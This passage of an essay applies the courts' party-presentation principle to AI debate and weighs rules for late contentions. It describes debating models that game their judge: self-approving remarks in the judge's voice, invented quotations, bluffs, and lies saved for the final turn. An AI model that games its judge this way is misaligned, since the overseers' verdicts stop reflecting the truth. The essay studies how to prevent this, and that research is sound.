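The Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. It accepted that party presentation is "supple, not ironclad", and that judges may take modest initiative, such as correcting a party's obvious miscalculation of a deadline. But this panel had taken over the appeal. Sineneng-Smith's lawyer had adopted the outside organisations' argument, but Justice Ginsburg, writing for the court, asked how the lawyer could have done otherwise once the judges had shown which argument they favoured.

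In the next case, a juror in a Maryland murder trial visited the crime scene and told the other jurors about it. The lawyers agreed to remove him and continue with 11 jurors, who convicted Jeremiah Sweeney. Sweeney's only claim in federal court was that his lawyer should have asked for the remaining jurors to be questioned about what they had heard. The appeals court ordered a new trial because of a "combination of extraordinary failures from juror to judge to attorney". The Supreme Court reversed in *Clark v. Sweeney* (2025) because Sweeney had never made a claim about combined failures and the state had never had a chance to answer one. It told the appeals court to decide the claim he had made.

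Six months later, the Supreme Court ruled against the same appeals court again in *Margolin v. National Association of Immigration Judges* (*Order List*, 2026). The association had challenged a policy requiring immigration judges to get approval before speaking publicly about their work. Under a 1978 law, federal employees must take most workplace complaints to a special board before going to court. The association accepted this rule and argued only that its complaint was of a different kind.

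The appeals court rejected the argument. But President Trump had removed two of the board's members, leaving it with too few to act, and the judges wondered whether the 1978 law was still working as Congress had intended. If it was not, employees might be able to go straight to court after all. Neither side had suggested this and the judges had not asked them about it, but they sent the case back for the trial court to investigate. The Supreme Court reversed because the appeals court had asked whether the law still covered any claims, when the association had argued only that the law did not cover its own.

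The justices did not discuss why the jurisdiction exception did not excuse the appeals court, even though the issue was which court could hear the complaint. One explanation is that the exception exists to keep courts within their powers, whereas the appeals judges' theory would have given the trial court more power than either side claimed for it. The association had conceded that the 1978 law normally keeps covered complaints out of that court.

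### For and against leaving the issues to the parties

Miller, a federal appellate judge, argues that party presentation is justified more by the need for judicial neutrality than by fairness to the surprised party. In his view, supplemental briefs can largely cure surprise, but they do not remove the risk that a judge will develop arguments only for the side the judge sympathizes with.

Silberman took this view to its limit in a 1992 case. Insurance agents had challenged a government decision that let banks in small towns sell insurance nationwide. The appeals court noticed that Congress might have accidentally repealed the law that allowed them to sell insurance at all. The agents had deliberately not argued this, but the court asked for briefs on it and held that the law no longer existed. Silberman dissented. He thought the court should apply the law without asking whether it existed,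 because both sides agreed that it did.

The Supreme Court said the appeals court had been free to raise the question but had answered it wrongly, because the law was still in force. Silberman's approach would therefore have avoided an error, but only because the parties' shared assumption happened to be right.

Other contentions that judges supplied have also failed on the merits. When a different defendant properly raised the free-speech argument from *Sineneng-Smith*, the same appeals court accepted it again, and the Supreme Court rejected it in 2023. In 1999, another appeals court relied on a law about confessions that the government had chosen not to invoke, and the Supreme Court reversed that decision. The appeals court cited an article Miller wrote as a student, which argued that judges should consider that law on their own initiative. He now thinks the article was seriously mistaken.

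These failures are weak evidence that judges' own contentions are usually wrong. The Supreme Court hears few cases, so if an appeals court raises a good point that the parties missed, the Supreme Court may never review the decision. Little also names *Brown v. Board of Education*, which held school segregation unconstitutional, as one of the cases that come to mind when he asks how often the Supreme Court has gone beyond the parties' questions and arguments.

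In *Party presentation*, an earlier article about the Sweeney case, Little complains that the justices turned a sensible presumption into a binding rule without citing any statute or constitutional provision. Federal rules expressly let judges consider a plain error that nobody has mentioned. He also points out that lawyers differ in skill and resources. If judges can never go beyond what the lawyers say, a prisoner such as Sweeney, who was serving life plus 30 years, may stay in prison because of a lawyer's oversight.

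Little agrees with the justices that the appeals court should at least have asked Maryland to respond before ordering a new trial, so the main dispute is about what a court may do after hearing both sides. Miller worries that judges will help the side they favour, while Little worries that they will be unable to help the side with the worse lawyer. A judge may intervene both to help a favoured side and to make up for its worse lawyer, and it is hard to tell from the opinion which motive was stronger.

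The Supreme Court has not followed the party presentation principle consistently either. In *Sineneng-Smith*, the government had briefly mentioned that the appeals court had strayed from the parties' arguments, but it had not asked the justices to reverse for that reason. Miller and Chin both observe that the Court decided the case on that ground even though the parties had barely raised it.

### When a question becomes a contention

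Judges can introduce an issue by asking about it, without writing an order. Chin imagines that the judges in *Sineneng-Smith* had questioned the defendant's lawyer about other people's speech at the first hearing, and that the lawyer had then requested more briefing. The same issue would have come before the court, but it would have looked like the lawyer's idea. He suggests that the panel's mistake may have been "one of form rather than substance".

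The form matters a little, because an advocate can decline a judge's suggestion, as the insurance agents at first declined to question whether the law existed, and the opponent hears the suggestion at the same time. But few advocates will turn down an argument that a judge seems ready to accept. The agents changed their position after the court asked for briefs on the question.

Judges also don't have to adopt either party's exact position. When one side says a statute means A and the other says B, the court may conclude that it means C, as Speir and Mohebbi explain. The parties have put the statute's meaning in dispute, and the judges are responsible for getting it right. A question about C therefore stays within the issue the parties chose, although the court would still be wise to let both sides comment on C before adopting it.

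The wording of a question rarely shows whether the judge is raising a new contention. Justice Kennedy's questions about the photograph in *Yates* tested Badalamenti's own reading of the statute, and a bad answer could hurt him only by making that reading less convincing. Suppose a judge in *Margolin* had asked the government's lawyer whether the board had enough members to decide cases. The judge might have wanted only to know what would happen to the association's complaint if it lost. But if the judge planned to rule for the association because the board had too few members, the same question would introduce a new contention.

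Judges can therefore ask freely at the hearing, as long as they are careful about how they use the answers. An answer that shows a flaw in an existing contention can count immediately. If an answer would give one side a separate way to win, that side should have to adopt the argument, and the other side should get time to reply. An advocate who agrees with a judge's new theory is making a contention for the first time at oral argument, so a court that would have disregarded the theory if the advocate had thought of it should be just as reluctant to accept it from a judge.

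## A rule against late arguments in AI debate

A court that hears a contention too late can order more briefs or leave the point for another case. An AI debate normally ends in a verdict, and in training the verdict becomes a reward. If the last speaker makes a false claim and wins with it, the model learns to save false claims for the end.

In the holiday debate from the 2018 proposal, Alice recommends Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Suppose Bob says for the first time in the final statement that every flight to Alaska is full. If he is lying, Alice could prove it with a timetable, but she has no turn left. But the judge needs to know about the flights if the claim is true, and Bob may have had no reason to check them until Alice's last answer made them matter. A rule requiring the judge to ignore every late point would stop the lie, but it would also exclude true refutations that an honest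 debater found late.

### Verdicts that came too soon

Judges in the story debates could always ask for another round, though each extra round slightly lowered their score. Michael and colleagues looked at the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, about 24 of the 154, and found that some judges had stopped too early. In 25% of these debates, the judge decided after a single round, before either debater had replied to the other. In another 8%, the judge switched to the other answer and stopped before the debater who had just fallen behind could respond.

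They propose making judges wait at least one more round in both situations, or rewarding correct verdicts more heavily. They suspect that judges stopped early because reading another round took effort that the scoring didn't account for. Feeling certain was also a poor reason to stop, because when judges reported at least 95% confidence, they were right only 88% of the time.

If an extra round had corrected all eight or so of these verdicts, accuracy would have risen from 84% to about 90%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because many of the wrong verdicts had several causes, such as an honest debater who overlooked good evidence. The percentages for early stopping also cover only the wrong verdicts. If judges reached a quarter of their correct verdicts after one round too, then stopping early doesn't explain the mistakes, and an extra round would give dishonest debaters another chance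 to overturn correct verdicts. Michael and colleagues did not test this remedy.

The extra round is easy to enforce because it depends only on the judge's recorded probabilities, so nobody has to decide whether an argument is new. But it misses some late lies. A judge who goes from 60% to 99% confidence in the same answer after a false claim in the third round hasn't switched sides, so the judge can stop immediately.

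### What a rebuttal added in training

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026, measured the effect of extra debate turns when models train on the judge's verdicts. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, uses a model's judgments as the reward. Reward hacking means raising that reward without doing the task better. One model played both Alice, who solved a competition-style mathematics problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. The judge, a smaller model that was not trained, voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was her share of the votes, and Bob's was the remaining share.

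The study compared one, two and three turns. When the judge read only Alice's solution, it soon became unreliable. More than halfway through training, nearly all of Alice's solutions contained remarks approving her own work, written as if she were the judge or Bob. Her accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell. When Bob added a critique as a second turn, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that level. When she was trained on the known correct answers, which would be unavailable in the situations debate is meant for, it reached 77.3%.

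A third turn, in which Alice answered the critique, made no difference with this judge in preliminary runs. The researchers then weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words. With the weakened judge, three turns worked better than two, and two better than one. With all three turns, Alice became almost as accurate as she had with the normal judge and two turns.

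The transcripts suggest a reason. In the two-turn version, Bob spoke last, and he learned to bluff the weakened judge by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or accusing her of misreading the problem. A rebuttal let Alice point out these bluffs. In one debate, her answer was correct, and Bob urged the judge to look hard at her calculus without naming a mistake. She replied that the derivative was standard and explained what it showed, and the judge accepted her answer. As training went on, though, she also used capital letters, bold type and accusations against Bob in her rebuttals.

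This is evidence for letting the other side reply, but it does not test a late-argument rule. Alice's instructions for the rebuttal were to argue against the critique as hard as she could, and they did not forbid new points. She also had the last word, so she could have bluffed in turn. The damage was limited because the judge had to decide whether her original final answer was correct, so she could not win by switching to a different one. The weakened judge evidently gained more from hearing a reply to Bob than it lost from the risk of an unanswered claim by Alice. That risk would probably be greater on subjects where the judge cannot check a claim by calculating.

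### When a reply should count

Economists had asked long before whether the order of arguments should affect their weight. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, studied a simple model of a debate. Suppose an expert has compared two television channels on each of five weekdays, and the better channel is the one that won more days. Two debaters, one for each channel, know all five results, but the listener knows none. The debaters have time to reveal only two results between them. They cannot lie, and each reveals only results that favour their own channel.

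The five results have 32 possible combinations. The listener announces in advance which arguments will win, with the aim of choosing the wrong channel in as few of the 32 cases as possible.

| Procedure | Fewest possible mistakes |
|---|---|
| One debater reveals two results | 4 |
| Both debaters reveal one result at the same time | 5 |
| One debater reveals a result and the other replies | 3 |

A reply helps a little. The best rule for judging replies is odd because it treats equally informative days differently. For example, the listener might accept only Tuesday as an answer to Monday. If a debater answers Monday with Thursday instead, the listener can infer that Tuesday supports the other side.

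People seem to reason this way without being taught. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students how they would answer a report that favoured the rival channel on Tuesday. The students could cite Wednesday or Thursday, and about 69% chose Wednesday, although both days carried the same information. Wednesday is the obvious reply, so skipping it looks like an admission that it doesn't help.

The same reasoning could apply to a late contention. If a debater has read the whole story and knows of a decisive passage, the judge would expect to see it early. When it comes late, the judge could infer that the debater doubted it or wanted to keep the opponent from answering it. That inference is unfair to a debater who has only just found the passage.

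However, a rule that sounds sensible, such as requiring debaters to stay on topic, may lead to worse verdicts. In a version of the model with five cities, Glazer and Rubinstein considered a listener who accepts a reply only if it concerns a city in the same group as the first debater's city, where the groups are Far Eastern cities and all others. The listener makes seven mistakes under this rule, but only four if a single debater is allowed to present two cities from the same group instead.

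Their model also contains a procedure that makes no mistakes. The first debater lists three days that their channel supposedly won, and cannot replace a day once it is refuted. The second debater wins by proving that the channel did not win just one of the listed days. If the channel won three days, the first debater can give a true list, which leaves nothing to refute. If it won two or fewer, every list of three contains a false entry.

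This is a good theoretical argument for making debaters state their whole case early. Letting the opponent speak last does no harm in the model because nobody can fake a refutation. The debaters also know everything from the start, so they never discover a good point late. In AI debate, verified quotations make some refutations hard to fake, but they don't help a debater who needs three rounds to find the error.

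### New arguments in school debating

Competitive debating has a rule against late arguments, which AI debate lacks. *Article XI*, the debate rules for California's high school state championship, divides a debate into constructive speeches, in which teams build their cases, and shorter rebuttals. In policy debate, where teams have two debaters, each team gives two eight-minute constructive speeches and two five-minute rebuttals. Judges should disregard new arguments in the rebuttals, except responses to arguments that first appeared in the speech immediately before. Debaters may always offer new analysis of earlier arguments.

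Without the exception for responses, the rule would be unfair. In the parliamentary format, the opposition gives its second constructive speech and then its rebuttal, and the government closes the debate. The closing speech is the government's first chance to answer new arguments from that constructive speech, so the rules let it do so. The opposition cannot answer back, which is tolerable because the government may use its closing speech only to reply.

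Schumacher, in *New Arguments in Rebuttals*, describes practice in the NCFCA, another American league. If a team has argued that a plan would harm the environment, favour certain groups and lengthen waiting times, it should not add in a rebuttal that the plan would also offend an ally. More evidence about waiting times would be fine, especially if the opponents had asked for it. A fourth objection is unfair because the opponents can no longer question the team about it and have probably already planned their remaining time. Schumacher adds that most teams that do this are inexperienced or disorganised, and few are trying to surprise their opponents.

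The leagues' rule resembles the courts' distinction between a new contention and further support for an old one. But leagues adopted it to make contests fair, and without an answer key they can't tell whether it makes verdicts more accurate. An AI debate doesn't need to be fair to the dishonest debater, and fairness matters there only as far as it helps the judge find the truth.

### Four ways to treat a late contention

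One option is to exclude late arguments. Both debaters write their opening speeches at the same time and state their contentions in them. In a second round, each can add contentions that the other's opening has made relevant, and then the list closes. After that, debaters may explain the listed contentions, add evidence or attack them, but the judge disregards any new ones. Bob's claim about the flights would therefore not count, even if it were true.

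A rule against new contentions can still allow late refutations. If Bob had listed the short wait for a passport as a ground, Alice could show in the last round that the passport office had closed. The rule would also allow the planted invoice in the debate about *The Cool War*, because it supported the honest debater's opening claim that the Russian had framed the Cubans. A ban on all new evidence would have kept the invoice out. An exclusion rule loses only those late discoveries that would give a debater a separate way to win.

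Alternatively, a debater may raise a new contention at any time, but the opponent then gets an extra turn to answer it. The opponent may not use that turn to raise another contention, because otherwise the debate might never end. This rule is equivalent to supplemental briefing in court. It takes more of the judge's time, and it fails if the new contention is false but the opponent's reply cannot expose that. An obfuscated argument, for example, would be just as hard to answer in an extra turn.

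A judge could also hear a late contention without a reply and give it less weight than the same point in an opening speech. The reasoning about the skipped weekday partly supports this discount. The discount requires no extra turn, but the judge has to apply it consistently. This may be difficult, since a person who has just heard that all the flights are full may find it hard to believe the claim only partly.

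The remaining option is to leave the length open, as in the story debates, so that a debater who makes a false claim always risks a rebuttal. The compulsory extra round would strengthen this design. A program could instead decide at random after each round whether to end the debate. But if everybody knows that there will be at most six rounds, a debater can make a false claim in the sixth without risking a rebuttal.

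Researchers have tested parts of these designs, but not the designs themselves.

| Design | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude | The 2018 digit game, where early commitment made lying harder | The liar committed to an answer, not to grounds for it |
| Admit with a reply | *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* | Every debate of a given length had the same turns, whether or not anyone raised a new point |
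| Admit at a discount | None | Whether judges can apply a discount at all |
| Leave the length open | Michael and colleagues | They did not compare open with fixed length while keeping everything else the same |

In their detective debates, Liu and colleagues barred debaters from introducing new evidence in the rebuttal. This came close to testing a rule against late arguments, but they applied the ban to every debate, so its effect is unknown.

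A rule against late arguments may hardly matter in some settings, because it can improve a debate only if late speeches affect the verdict. Later rounds made little difference to the judges in Kenton and colleagues' study or to those in the successful pairings in Elasky and colleagues' study.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A judge who disregards late contentions is right in 80% of debates. The honest debater speaks last half the time, and whoever speaks last raises a new contention. Call the judge's accuracy without late contentions *a*. The rescue rate, *r*, is the share of wrong verdicts that an honest late contention would correct. The deception rate, *f*, is the share of right verdicts that a dishonest one would overturn. Admitting late contentions then changes accuracy by

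½[(1 − a)r − af]

Suppose *r* is 0.4 and *f* is 0.25. When the honest debater speaks last, the late contention corrects 40% of the 20% of verdicts that would have been wrong, a gain of 8 percentage points. When the dishonest debater speaks last, it overturns 25% of the 80% that would have been right, a loss of 20 points. Averaged over the two cases, accuracy falls by 6 points, from 80% to 74%.

Accuracy falls even though an honest late contention is more likely to succeed than a dishonest one. At 80% accuracy, the judge starts with four times as many right verdicts that could be overturned as wrong ones that could be corrected. Admitting late contentions therefore improves accuracy only if the rescue rate is more than four times the deception rate.

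If the opponent can reply, a dishonest one will persuade the judge to reject some true contentions, so *r* drops to 0.3. An honest one will expose most of the false contentions, so *f* drops to 0.05. Admitting late contentions then raises accuracy by 1 point, to 81%.

| Treatment of late contentions | r | f | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Admit without a reply | 0.4 | 0.25 | −6 points |
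| Admit with a reply | 0.3 | 0.05 | +1 point |
| Discount that halves both rates | 0.2 | 0.125 | −3 points |
| One-in-five chance that the debate ends before the reply | 0.32 | 0.09 | −0.4 points |

Applying the same discount to true and false late contentions halves the loss, but excluding them all would remove it. To do better than exclusion, the judge would have to discount false contentions more heavily than true ones, perhaps by giving full weight only to contentions that come with a verified quotation.

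Allowing a reply improves accuracy by only one point, and if replies left the deception rate above 7.5%, excluding late arguments would be the better rule. Replies also make debates longer, and such a small gain may not be worth the time.

Admitting late contentions without a reply can help a less accurate judge. If *a* is 0.6 and late contentions have the original rates of 0.4 and 0.25, admitting them raises accuracy by half a point, because there are more wrong verdicts to correct. But a judge who is wrong so often is probably also easier to deceive, which would raise *f*.

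The formula treats the debaters' other speeches as fixed, but training would change them. If unanswered contentions won debates, both debaters would learn to hold back their best material. The judge would hear less in the earlier rounds, and *a* would fall. This is a reason to prefer exclusion or a guaranteed reply even where the formula slightly favours open admission.

Researchers could estimate both rates fairly easily by running debates on questions with known answers. One group of judges would read the full debate and another would read it without the final speech, and the researchers would count how often the verdicts differed in each direction. A third group could read the full debate plus a reply to the final speech. Repeating the experiment after the debaters had trained under each rule would show how much they had adapted.

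### Who decides what is new

Someone has to recognise a new contention before it can be excluded, answered on demand or discounted. Schumacher's league has no written rule and leaves this to the judge, partly because the judge is best placed to decide and partly because officials could not enforce a rule fairly or quickly. The Oregon School Activities Association (OSAA) has a written rule for parliamentary debate but also relies on the judge, because it does not let debaters interrupt to object.

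California's parliamentary format lets debaters interrupt a rebuttal when they hear a new argument. The debater calls out "Point of Order", and the clock stops. The debater then has 15 seconds to say why the argument is new, and the other team has 15 seconds to respond. The judge does not announce a ruling during the debate. Judges should disregard new arguments even when nobody objects.

An AI debate could copy this procedure with little extra work, since the opponent knows the subject and has an incentive to catch violations. But a dishonest debater would also object to legitimate refutations to get the judge to ignore them. A small penalty for each failed objection would discourage this, but it would also make an honest debater hesitate to object when the judge often rules wrongly.

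In both leagues the judge hears the argument before deciding to disregard it, and may be unable to forget it. Under US evidence law, by contrast, a trial judge can keep relevant evidence from the jury if the danger of misleading them substantially outweighs its value. In one proposal for AI debate, based on this idea, a mediator would screen the debaters' arguments and remove those that break the rules before the debate judge sees them. Developers could also train the debaters not to make such arguments.

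Screening would solve the problem of forgetting, but a mediator with power to remove arguments is dangerous. If it removed the honest debater's decisive refutation by mistake, the debate judge would never know. A mediator capable enough to understand the arguments might also be a model that nobody has shown to be honest. The mediator should therefore check only whether each late speech adds a ground that is not in the list of contentions, without assessing whether the ground is true. People could read a sample of the removed passages to check its work. No debate experiment has tried such a mediator.

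Even this narrow job becomes hard when contentions are vague. Bob could open by claiming that Alaska is impractical and later say that the full flights are an example of what he meant. Barnes and colleagues considered making debaters commit to claims in advance, but found that dishonest debaters reinterpreted their commitments to suit the current argument. The rules could require each contention to give a specific reason. In a doubtful case, the mediator could also ask a copy of Bob saved at the opening what problems he had in mind, and treat the contention about flights as new if the copy never mentions them.

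Barnes and colleagues' own protocol largely avoids the question, because each round is confined to one disputed objection and a debater cannot raise a separate ground. They worried that speaking first or last might be an advantage, so they had both debaters write at the same time. When the debate reaches its round limit, both sides' final objections go unanswered, and neither side alone has the last word. The drawback is that an honest debater who realises in the fourth round that a different objection would have won cannot go back to it.

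### Overloaded openings

A rule against late arguments could make debates worse even if every debater follows it, because debaters who can't add contentions later have a reason to include every one they can in the opening speech. Twenty contentions would use up the judge's attention, and the honest debater would have to answer each weak one or risk the judge thinking it was sound.

A limit on length is the simplest protection. Michael and colleagues settled on 750 characters after pilot debates in which debaters did not always use longer limits, and shorter ones sometimes left no room for a complete argument. Without a limit in the training study, Bob's critiques grew longer and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of 50 to 150 words stopped this, but they also left Bob little room to explain a subtle error.

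A tight limit on openings conflicts with a strict exclusion rule. The less debaters can say at the start, the more often honest ones will have to omit a point that later proves decisive. The second round of contentions reduces this conflict, because by then each debater knows what the other is relying on.

Another protection is to penalize weak contentions. In Glazer and Rubinstein's procedure without mistakes, one false entry loses the debate, so nobody gains by padding the list. In real debates, this rule would punish honest debaters for slips. Michael and colleagues chose not to tell their judges to vote against anyone caught in a falsehood, because honest debaters sometimes misread the story. In 8% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. A milder version would reduce a debater's reward for each contention that the opponent refuted.

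Simultaneous openings also help. Michael and colleagues chose them partly so that a dishonest debater would have to invent a convincing account before seeing the honest one. If that debater must also commit to its grounds in its opening, it has to guess which lies the honest debater will be unable to refute.

### When the judge's question prompts the new point

Suppose the judge asks in the last round whether there are flights to both places, and Bob answers that the flights to Alaska are full. Under strict exclusion, the judge must disregard this answer. Debaters would learn to give empty answers, and questions would be useless just when the judge had worked out what mattered.

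But if every answer counts, debaters can use the judge's questions to get around the rule. Bob could mention that getting to Alaska is difficult and wait for the judge to ask why. California's rules for cross-examination in policy debate partly prevent this by limiting questions to material that the person answering has already presented. That limit would be too strict for a judge in AI debate, who may need to ask about something both debaters have left out.

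The distinction that suits appellate courts can also work here, so Alice should get a turn to reply only if Bob's answer gives him a separate reason to win. The judge does not have to classify every answer correctly, because the program could refuse to accept a verdict until both debaters have had a chance to respond to the last set of answers.

The order of speaking matters too. In the story debates, the judge spoke first in each round, then one debater, then the other. The second debater could comment on the first one's answer, but the first could reply only if there was another round. A judge could instead put the question to both debaters at once, have them answer without seeing each other's reply, and then give each a short turn to respond. Bob would still learn from the question what was worrying the judge, but so would Alice, and she could check the timetable before he mentioned it.
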